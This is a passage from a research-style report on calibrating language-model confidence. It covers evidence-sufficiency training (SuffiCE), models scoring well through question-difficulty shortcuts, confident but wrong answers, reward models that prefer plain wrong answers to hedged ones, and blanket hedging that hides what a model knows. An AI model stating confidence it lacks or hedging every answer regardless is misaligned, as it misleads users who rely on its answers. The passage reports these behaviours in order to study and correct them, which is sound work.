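The version trained on complete evidence had roughly the same Brier scores as simple rescaling on MedQA and MuSiQue, and on MIMIC it did worse than the untrained signal. It can learn which cases are hard, but none of its training examples have evidence missing. On MuSiQue, however, SuffiCE trained on 1,500 different examples and this version on 200, repeated many times, so some of SuffiCE's gain may come from having more examples. Training on 1,500 different questions with complete evidence would show how much.

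### The link that settles the answer

One MuSiQue question asks who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia. The answer takes three steps:

1. The most common religion in Southeast Asia is Islam.
2. The first convert, according to the paragraph supplied, was Ali.
3. Ali appointed Abu Musa Ashaari as arbitrator.

A model given the first two paragraphs has two of the three links in the chain, but it still lacks the name that the question asks for. On questions of this kind, the untrained signal averaged 0.71 with the first two links, although the model answered correctly only 6% of the time. SuffiCE's confidence was 0.16, which is still too high but much closer to the 6% accuracy.

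With an error penalty of 1, a model following the untrained signal would answer and lose an average of 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88 points, while one following SuffiCE would look for the third paragraph.

SuffiCE's advantage holds when the number of useful paragraphs is the same. Li and colleagues compared states that each had two of the three links. The untrained signal was about the same for all of them, but SuffiCE's confidence, like the success rate, was low when the first two links were present and higher whenever the last link was present.

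In medicine, the decisive evidence varies from patient to patient. One MedQA case describes a two-day-old boy who is vomiting bile and hasn't passed any stool. He has Hirschsprung disease, in which nerve cells are missing from part of the bowel. An X-ray suggests a blockage low in the bowel, but several conditions could cause that. A biopsy that finds no nerve cells confirms the diagnosis. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

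| Evidence shown | Correct answers | Untrained signal | SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 20% | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and examination | 40% | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History and X-ray | 40% | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 100% | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Everything | 100% | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The untrained signal was nearly at its maximum from the start. SuffiCE's confidence barely changed when the X-ray was added and rose sharply when the biopsy was added. It was still too high early on, at 0.50 when the model was right 20% of the time. With a threshold of 50%, the model would have diagnosed the boy from the X-ray, although it was wrong in six of ten attempts at that stage. With a threshold of 75%, it would have waited for the biopsy.

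### Evidence or difficulty?

A model could score well on many confidence tests just by learning which kinds of question are harder, without examining its own knowledge or the evidence.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well this shortcut works. They used a separate model with 22.7 million parameters, which stores very little knowledge, to turn each question into a list of numbers. A classifier with no access to Llama-3-8B learned to predict from these numbers alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 on six question sets.

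On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the question-only classifier scored 0.83 and a probe that read Llama's internal state scored 0.89, so most of Llama's apparent self-knowledge could have come from the question. When Seo and colleagues trained and tested on different subject areas, the classifier's score fell to 0.58 and the probe's to 0.70. The probe did use information about Llama, but its original score greatly overstated how well it would work on new subjects.

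SuffiCE's change correlation rules out the simplest version of this shortcut. It always compares two versions of the same question, so a model that had learned only the question's difficulty would give both the same confidence and get no credit.

The model could still take a subtler shortcut by learning that a biopsy usually settles a case, or that the last link usually gives the answer, without judging the individual case. To test this, Li and colleagues compared only states with the same kind of evidence, such as all patients with just a history, and correlated confidence with success within each group. For Qwen3.5-9B, training raised this correlation from 0.14 to 0.45 on MIMIC, but only from 0.19 to 0.23 on MuSiQue. With SuffiCE, the model therefore learned something about individual patients, but on MuSiQue it seems to have learned mainly to recognise whether the last link was there.

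A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained only on Kimi K2.6's success rates, predicted those rates at least as accurately by Brier score as a trained copy of Kimi did. This is useful to a developer who can't retrain the model that gives the answers. It also suggests that much of what SuffiCE measures can be judged from the question and the evidence, without self-knowledge.

### What confidence-trained models track

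In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer examined what a model learns when it is trained to predict its own accuracy. They trained ten small open models on multiple-choice questions about science and other academic subjects, medicine, and arithmetic. Before answering, each model predicted the probability it would give to the correct option. A linear probe on the model's final layer produced the prediction, and training adjusted both the probe and the model. The test questions covered different topics or types of calculation from the training questions.

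Training raised the average correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73. (The first figure is for percentages the models wrote out, so part of the gain may come from using a probe.) But on many questions, confidence followed something other than accuracy. Yax and colleagues call it output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one option:

consistency = 1 − H/ln M

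Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. The formula gives 0 when all options are equally probable and 1 when the model is certain of one option.

Consistency and accuracy are usually similar, because a competent model concentrates its probability on right answers. But a model that is reliably wrong has high consistency and low accuracy. For example, if it gives 97% to one wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its consistency is about 0.88 and its accuracy is 1%.

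Qwen3.5-9B showed both patterns. On medical questions, its trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Many questions it almost always got wrong received high confidence, and none received less than 25%, the success rate of a blind guess. On arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test resembled the training. Their arithmetic test used single-digit multipliers, and the training questions included multiplications by larger numbers. The medical test covered specialties absent from training, such as ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency instead. Across all the test questions, confidence was closer to accuracy on those that resembled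 the training questions and closer to consistency on the rest.

On the science and medical sets, confidence began to follow consistency early in training. Later it came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the test questions. When Yax and colleagues moved the probe to the middle of the network, confidence still followed consistency but lost most of its advantage in following accuracy on arithmetic. The consistency signal therefore does not come only from the answer the final layer is about to produce.

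So the worry about difficulty is partly right. On familiar topics, these models learned how well they do on each kind of question, much as an outside observer could. On unfamiliar topics, they used a signal about themselves, but that signal, like agreement among samples, can't reveal a misconception.

The questions in this study came without documents, so it doesn't directly test whether confidence follows evidence, but it does suggest where SuffiCE might fail. A persuasive but false document could make a model give the same wrong answer every time, and confidence that follows the consistency of its answers would then rise. Li and colleagues already have ten answers for each state, so they could check whether SuffiCE's confidence stays low when all ten agree on a wrong answer.

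Their transfer results fit the view that part of what a model learns is specific to its training dataset. Qwen3.5-9B answers about 81% of MIMIC states correctly and 50% of MedQA states. After training on MIMIC, it was too confident on MedQA. Its Brier score there was 0.189, better than the 0.268 before training but worse than the 0.107 after training on MedQA itself. After training on MedQA, it was too cautious on MIMIC, where its Brier score rose from 0.124 to 0.167. AUROC improved in both directions. A model trained elsewhere could therefore give a hospital some help with ranking, but the hospital should rescale the model's confidence on its own cases.

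### False and distracting passages

SuffiCE varies how much evidence the model has and which pieces, but all of it is genuine. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also trained on passages that contradict the right answer. Before training, adding irrelevant passages to one that contained the answer made two models more confident on average. Adding contradictory passages left their confidence about the same, although their calibration got much worse.

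NOVA trains a model to follow three rules: ignore irrelevant passages, rely on its own knowledge if no passage helps, and do the same if passages conflict. For each training question, the model wrote several responses that judged the passages before giving an answer and a confidence. Liu and colleagues discarded responses that misjudged the passages or didn't apply the rules and, of the rest, kept the one with the best Brier score. They then trained the model to imitate about 2,000 such responses.

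With passages from a real search system, the average ECE of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters fell from 0.49 to 0.30. That is a large improvement, but the models were still badly calibrated. One reason may be that the selection of responses favours lucky guesses made with certainty. Even if a model answers a question correctly only half the time, a correct answer with 100% confidence gets a perfect Brier score. SuffiCE's target confidence for the same question would be 50%.

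The rule about conflicts is also crude. If a research institute and an anonymous post disagree, the model should give more weight to the institute, but the rule requires it to disregard both.

### Success is not the same as support

SuffiCE's target is the chance that a particular model will answer correctly, which can be higher or lower than what the evidence supports.

SuffiCE learns to be confident in some answers that the evidence doesn't fully support, because the model can fill gaps itself. On the three-link questions, success was high with only two links if one of them was the last. The paragraphs then don't establish the whole chain, but the model can remember the missing fact or pick the most likely name from the last paragraph.

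It can be lower when the model fails to use the evidence it has. Another MuSiQue question is when the people who first brought slaves to New York reached the country where *The Lord of the Rings* was filmed. According to the three paragraphs, the filming took place in New Zealand, the Dutch first brought slaves to New York, and the Dutch navigator Abel Tasman first sighted New Zealand on 13 December 1642. Together they support the answer well, but Qwen3.5-9B got it right only 30% of the time, and SuffiCE gave it 0.34. That score is useful for deciding whether to trust this model, but it understates the strength of the evidence. A developer who improves the model or lets it reason first (the experiments switched reasoning off) has to measure the targets again.

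In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) base the reward on how well the evidence supports an answer. In one of their tasks, a model that can see images lifts cups to find a red cylinder. If it has lifted two of four cups without finding the cylinder, each remaining cup has a 50% chance of hiding it. The simulator can calculate this chance exactly because it knows the rules of the game. A reward for correct answers would give 1 or 0 for guessing cup 4, depending on luck. Their reward is about −7 for that guess, whether or not the cylinder is there, and close to 0 for lifting another cup.

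The agent also gathers the evidence itself, whereas Li and colleagues prepared every evidence state in advance. On three benchmarks, training raised the share of attempts in which the agent answered with sufficient evidence from 8% to 51%, from 0.4% to 12%, and from 36% to 74%. Training didn't consistently improve the agent's written statements of which answers were still possible; the main change was that the agent acted on them. After training, the agent answered at most 2.2% of the time when the evidence was insufficient and its own statement named several possible answers, compared with 3% to 68% before.

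There is some evidence that a model learns more from a target of this kind than from the correct answers. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B that recommend flights to a user whose preferences they have to infer from earlier choices. One was trained on the flights the user really preferred, and the other on the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule. The first agreed with the program's best choice 69% of the time and the second 84%. The second model's uncertainty also matched the program's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.30.

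Measuring agreement with the program favours the version trained on it, but there is good reason to expect that version to have an advantage anyway. After one or two choices, the flight a user prefers depends partly on preferences that no one could have inferred yet, so the correct answer is partly a matter of luck in a way that the program's recommendation is not. Enough examples would average out this luck, as SuffiCE's ten answers per state begin to do.

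Researchers can calculate exact support only when they can list the possible answers and work out how likely each piece of evidence would be if each answer were true. They can do this for cups and simulated flight preferences, but not for a patient's record. SuffiCE needs only a known correct answer for each training question, so it can't be used to train a model directly on questions nobody has settled, such as climate projections.

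The tests of SuffiCE were also small, with 60 patients from MIMIC, 63 exam cases and 80 MuSiQue questions. The published margins of error measure differences between training runs on the same cases, so they don't measure how much the results would change with other patients. Li and colleagues haven't tried the method in a clinic, and none of their evidence states contained a false report, an unreliable source or several copies of one source.

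## Putting the right degree of confidence into words

SuffiCE produces a number that a program can act on, but most people who use a chatbot see only its sentences. A well-calibrated confidence helps them only if the wording conveys it. A model that is 60% confident may write "The war ended in 1648", which expresses no doubt. Or it may write "The war very likely ended in 1648", and the reader may take "very likely" to mean 90%. A developer has to check both whether the wording matches the model's confidence and how readers interpret it, because readers can still misinterpret wording that matches.

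### Measuring the two gaps

In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024), Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues had GPT-4 judge whether political statements were true and explain its verdicts. They then compared its stated certainty, after rescaling, with the assertiveness of each explanation, as scored by a model trained on human ratings. The rank correlation was only 0.3, where 1 would mean that greater certainty always came with a more assertive explanation.

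They also asked 467 people to rate explanations, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.15 with the model's certainty. That figure slightly understates how well GPT-4 does, because the survey included versions deliberately rewritten to sound more or less assertive. But even at the middle level of assertiveness, the correlation was only 0.19.

Wording is also a poor guide to accuracy. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, looked for hedges, such as "I think" or "might", in five open models' answers to 142 factual questions. They asked each question once in full and once with a key detail missing. Three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. The models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, which gives an AUROC of just 0.56. (The prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging.)

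Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) collected about 5,000 judgements from native speakers of seven languages for *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. Each person read a hedged answer and gave the lowest and highest confidence the AI seemed to have in it. English speakers' ranges averaged 23 percentage points, so even a single reader doesn't take a hedge to mean an exact number.

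Italian and Hindi speakers gave the least certain phrases higher values than most other groups, while Japanese speakers gave the most certain phrases lower values than everyone else. Some of this may come from the phrases themselves, since GPT-5 mini wrote them separately in each language. Still, hedges that a developer has tuned for English readers may not convey the same confidence when translated.

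### Raters' bias against uncertainty

Many assistants learn their style from preference training. Raters compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike hedging, the assistant learns to avoid it.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this in models from 2023. Base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, and the preference-trained versions did the opposite. An open reward model gave plain openings such as "It's" an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for expressions of certainty and −1.86 for expressions of doubt.

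The bias in the human ratings was much smaller. Expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters preferred and 5.02% of those they rejected. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so raters seem to have disliked doubt rather than liked emphatic certainty. They may also have rejected some hedged texts because the content was worse.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) removed that ambiguity by adding only "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to otherwise unchanged answers. All five reward models tested, including the one from Zhou and colleagues' study, scored a plain wrong answer higher than the same answer with the hedge. Hedging the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy at picking it by 22.6% on average.

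Much of this bias is fixable. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's internal state that separates hedged from plain versions of an answer, and reduced its influence. The reward models then tended to score plain wording higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, and hedged wording higher where they couldn't.

Preference training doesn't always reduce hedging, because the effect depends on who or what supplies the preferences. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language model rated the replies of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images. After training on those ratings, LLaVA used "appears to be" about twice as often and "seems to be" about four times as often. The counts don't show whether the extra hedges were attached to wrong claims.

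### Hedging words without a fixed meaning

A model could use "probably" differently from people and still be useful if it always used the word for the same degree of confidence. A program could then translate each such word into a percentage.

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) measured how often seven models were right when they used each expression of confidence. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o was right in 20 of the 31 answers it called "fairly certain", or about 65%. When the researchers used these accuracy rates as confidence scores, the average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points on new questions from the same set and 17.7 on other question sets.

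Liu and Cohan repeated the test in May 2026 in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, using 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 question sets. They compared each expression with the model's internal confidence rather than its accuracy, and estimated that confidence from how much the model's sampled answers agreed.

The average error was about 0.12 within a question set and 0.20 across sets. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Most models seemed to rank their expressions consistently, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 between question sets for 11 of the 13. But the ranking included "no hedge" as an expression, and without it the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models mostly distinguish between hedging and not hedging, and their choice of hedge adds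 little information.

Both studies found that answers given with the same expression of confidence, such as "likely", tend to be correct more often on question sets where the model is more accurate overall. A reader who learned what "likely" means on easy questions will therefore trust it too much on hard ones. A developer who wants to translate hedges into probabilities needs separate probabilities for each kind of task.

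### Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration

Another approach is to start with a confidence level and choose words that convey it. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents RALC, a method that doesn't retrain the model but rewrites its finished reply so that readers should perceive the right level of confidence.

RALC first estimates how confident the reply would sound to readers. Three small language models each rate its confidence three times, from 0 to 100, ignoring whether the content is true. RALC then fits a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β, to the nine ratings. Its mean, α/(α + β), is the typical reading, and its concentration, α + β, is higher when the ratings agree.

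The next step rescales the mean, μ, using questions with known answers:

new logit = w × logit(μ) + b, where logit(μ) = ln(μ/(1 − μ))

This is Platt scaling, and w and b are the two fitted numbers. The concentration stays the same, because we can't tell from the correct answers how much readers ought to agree.

RALC can also start from a different signal, and agreement among samples worked best. Suppose 16 of 20 sampled replies have the same meaning. Then α is 16, β is 4 and the mean is 0.8. If w is 1 and b is −1, the logit falls from 1.39 to 0.39 and the new mean is about 0.6. The concentration stays at 20, so α becomes about 12 and β about 8.

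Finally, RALC looks for matching phrases in a list of hedges that Yeh and colleagues had prepared. Each phrase has its own Beta distribution, based on up to 180 ratings of sentences containing it. RALC takes the 30 phrases with the closest means, keeps the five whose whole distributions are closest, and has a language model rewrite the reply in line with those phrases without changing its meaning.

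The table shows the ECE of the perceived confidence on TruthfulQA, using agreement among samples as the signal.

| Model | Original reply | Prompt asking for hedges | RALC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.374 | 0.350 | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.394 | 0.254 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.413 | 0.247 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.392 | 0.375 | 0.179 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.209 | 0.204 | 0.096 |

Asking the model to hedge hardly helped, while RALC cut ECE by 45% on average. It cut ECE by 50% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice academic questions, and by 59% on SQuAD 2.0, whose questions are about a given passage. Scaling fitted on one question set also lowered the average ECE on the other two.

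RALC was much less successful at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.64 on MMLU, from 0.50 to 0.59 on SQuAD 2.0 and from 0.61 to 0.66 on TruthfulQA. The signal it used, agreement among samples, had an AUROC of only about 0.65, and rewriting can't add information that the signal lacks. Much of the gain in calibration therefore probably comes from making replies sound less confident in general. On TruthfulQA, the original replies sounded 83% confident on average and were right 49% of the time, so hedging every reply to about 50% would also have given a low ECE.

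Yeh and colleagues also didn't test the rewritten replies on people. The same three models rated the phrases and judged the results. The models' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human ratings, but their prompt included examples from the same human-rated source, which may have inflated the correlation.

Sampling 20 replies per question also takes a lot of compute. Training the model to hedge accurately could avoid this, and *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites one such method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, that improved the calibration of hedges.

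### How wording changes what people rely on

Zhou and colleagues ran controlled experiments in which people answered difficult questions about capital cities with help from an imaginary AI called Marvin. In the first, 25 people saw only the opening words of each of Marvin's answers and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty or was a plain statement, and looked it up about 90% of the time when the opening expressed doubt. An answer without a hedge therefore comes across as a confident one.

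In three further experiments, each with 25 new participants, people found out after each of 50 rounds whether they had chosen well. When Marvin's wording always matched his accuracy, they made the right choice 97% of the time. In the other two experiments, Marvin misjudged his confidence five times in the first 20 rounds and was accurate for the remaining 30.

| Marvin's early mistakes | Right choices, first 20 rounds | Right choices, last 30 rounds |
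|---|---|---|
| Sounded certain when wrong | 76% | 86% |
| Sounded doubtful when right | 66% | 98% |

People recovered fully from Marvin's excessive doubt but not from his excessive certainty. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Hedges help only if they are on the answers that should be doubted. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers first hedged only the AI answers they knew were wrong. People's acceptance of the wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct answers barely changed (79% to 74%). When the AI's own uncertainty determined which answers were hedged, 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct answers. Acceptance then fell by 16 points for hedged wrong answers and by 18 points for correct answers, though neither change was statistically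 significant. Less accurately placed hedges may therefore make people more cautious about everything without helping them spot the errors.

### One answer at three levels of support

A reader who sees a word like "probably" knows to be careful but not what to check. A reply is better if it also gives the evidence and states what is missing.

Suppose a user asks whether a closed bridge has reopened, and a model with search results replies, "Yes, it definitely reopened on 4 May." The table gives a rewritten reply for each of three sets of results. Its percentages come from the earlier example of a claim with three sources.

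| Evidence | Justified confidence | Better reply |
|---|---|---|
| The council, a bus company and a local paper each report the reopening independently | 96% | "Yes, it reopened on 4 May. The council, the bus company and the local paper all confirm it." |
| Three articles report it, but two copied the first | 75% | "Probably. Three articles say it reopened on 4 May, but they all rely on one report. I haven't found a notice from the council, which would settle it." |
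| A plan from January gives 4 May as the target date | Unclear | "I can't tell. The January plan was to reopen it on 4 May, but I found nothing that confirms it happened. The council's road closures page should say." |

The first reply rightly has no hedge. The second would give a cautious driver a reason to check and a place to look. The third doesn't confirm the reopening but still includes the planned date, which a bare "I don't know" would have left out.

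### Telling informative humility from blanket hedging

Blanket hedging means attaching the same doubt to every answer, as in "I may be wrong, so please check with an expert." The warning is equally likely on right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help the reader tell them apart. Like over-abstention, it also hides the model's knowledge, because a near-certainty looks the same as a guess.

A grader may not be able to tell from one reply whether a hedge reflects doubt about that answer or a habit of hedging every answer, but comparing many replies shows the difference. In Sadi and colleagues' results, a hedge was 2.2 times as likely on a wrong answer as on a right one, so the models' hedges carried some information about whether an answer was right. If the models had hedged every answer, the ratio would have been 1.

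The scoring can also discourage blanket hedging. Fein and colleagues say that an ideal reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong answer. One way to turn this ranking into numbers is to average two scores, the first with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and the second with a penalty of 3. A hedged reply counts as an answer in the first score and as an abstention in the second.

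| Reply | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1 | −2 |
| Hedged answer | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

A model then scores best by answering plainly when it is more than 75% sure, hedging when it is between 50% and 75% sure, and abstaining below that. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 95% sure of 80 answers and 55% sure of another 20. On average, it would score 61 points by answering everything plainly, 37 by hedging everything, and 69 by hedging only the 20 uncertain answers. The answers are the same in all three cases, and about 87 of the 100 are right.

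This score doesn't measure whether the stated reason for the doubt is genuine. A grader can test that by supplying the information the reply describes as missing. If the reason is genuine, a council notice confirming that the bridge reopened should change the model's "probably" to a plain "yes", whereas a blanket hedge would remain.

Models rarely give a reason that the grader can test. Sadi and colleagues removed a key detail from their questions. Without Geronimo's name, for example, one question became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Of the 471 answers they did give, only 27 pointed out the missing context or stated who or what the model assumed the question was about.
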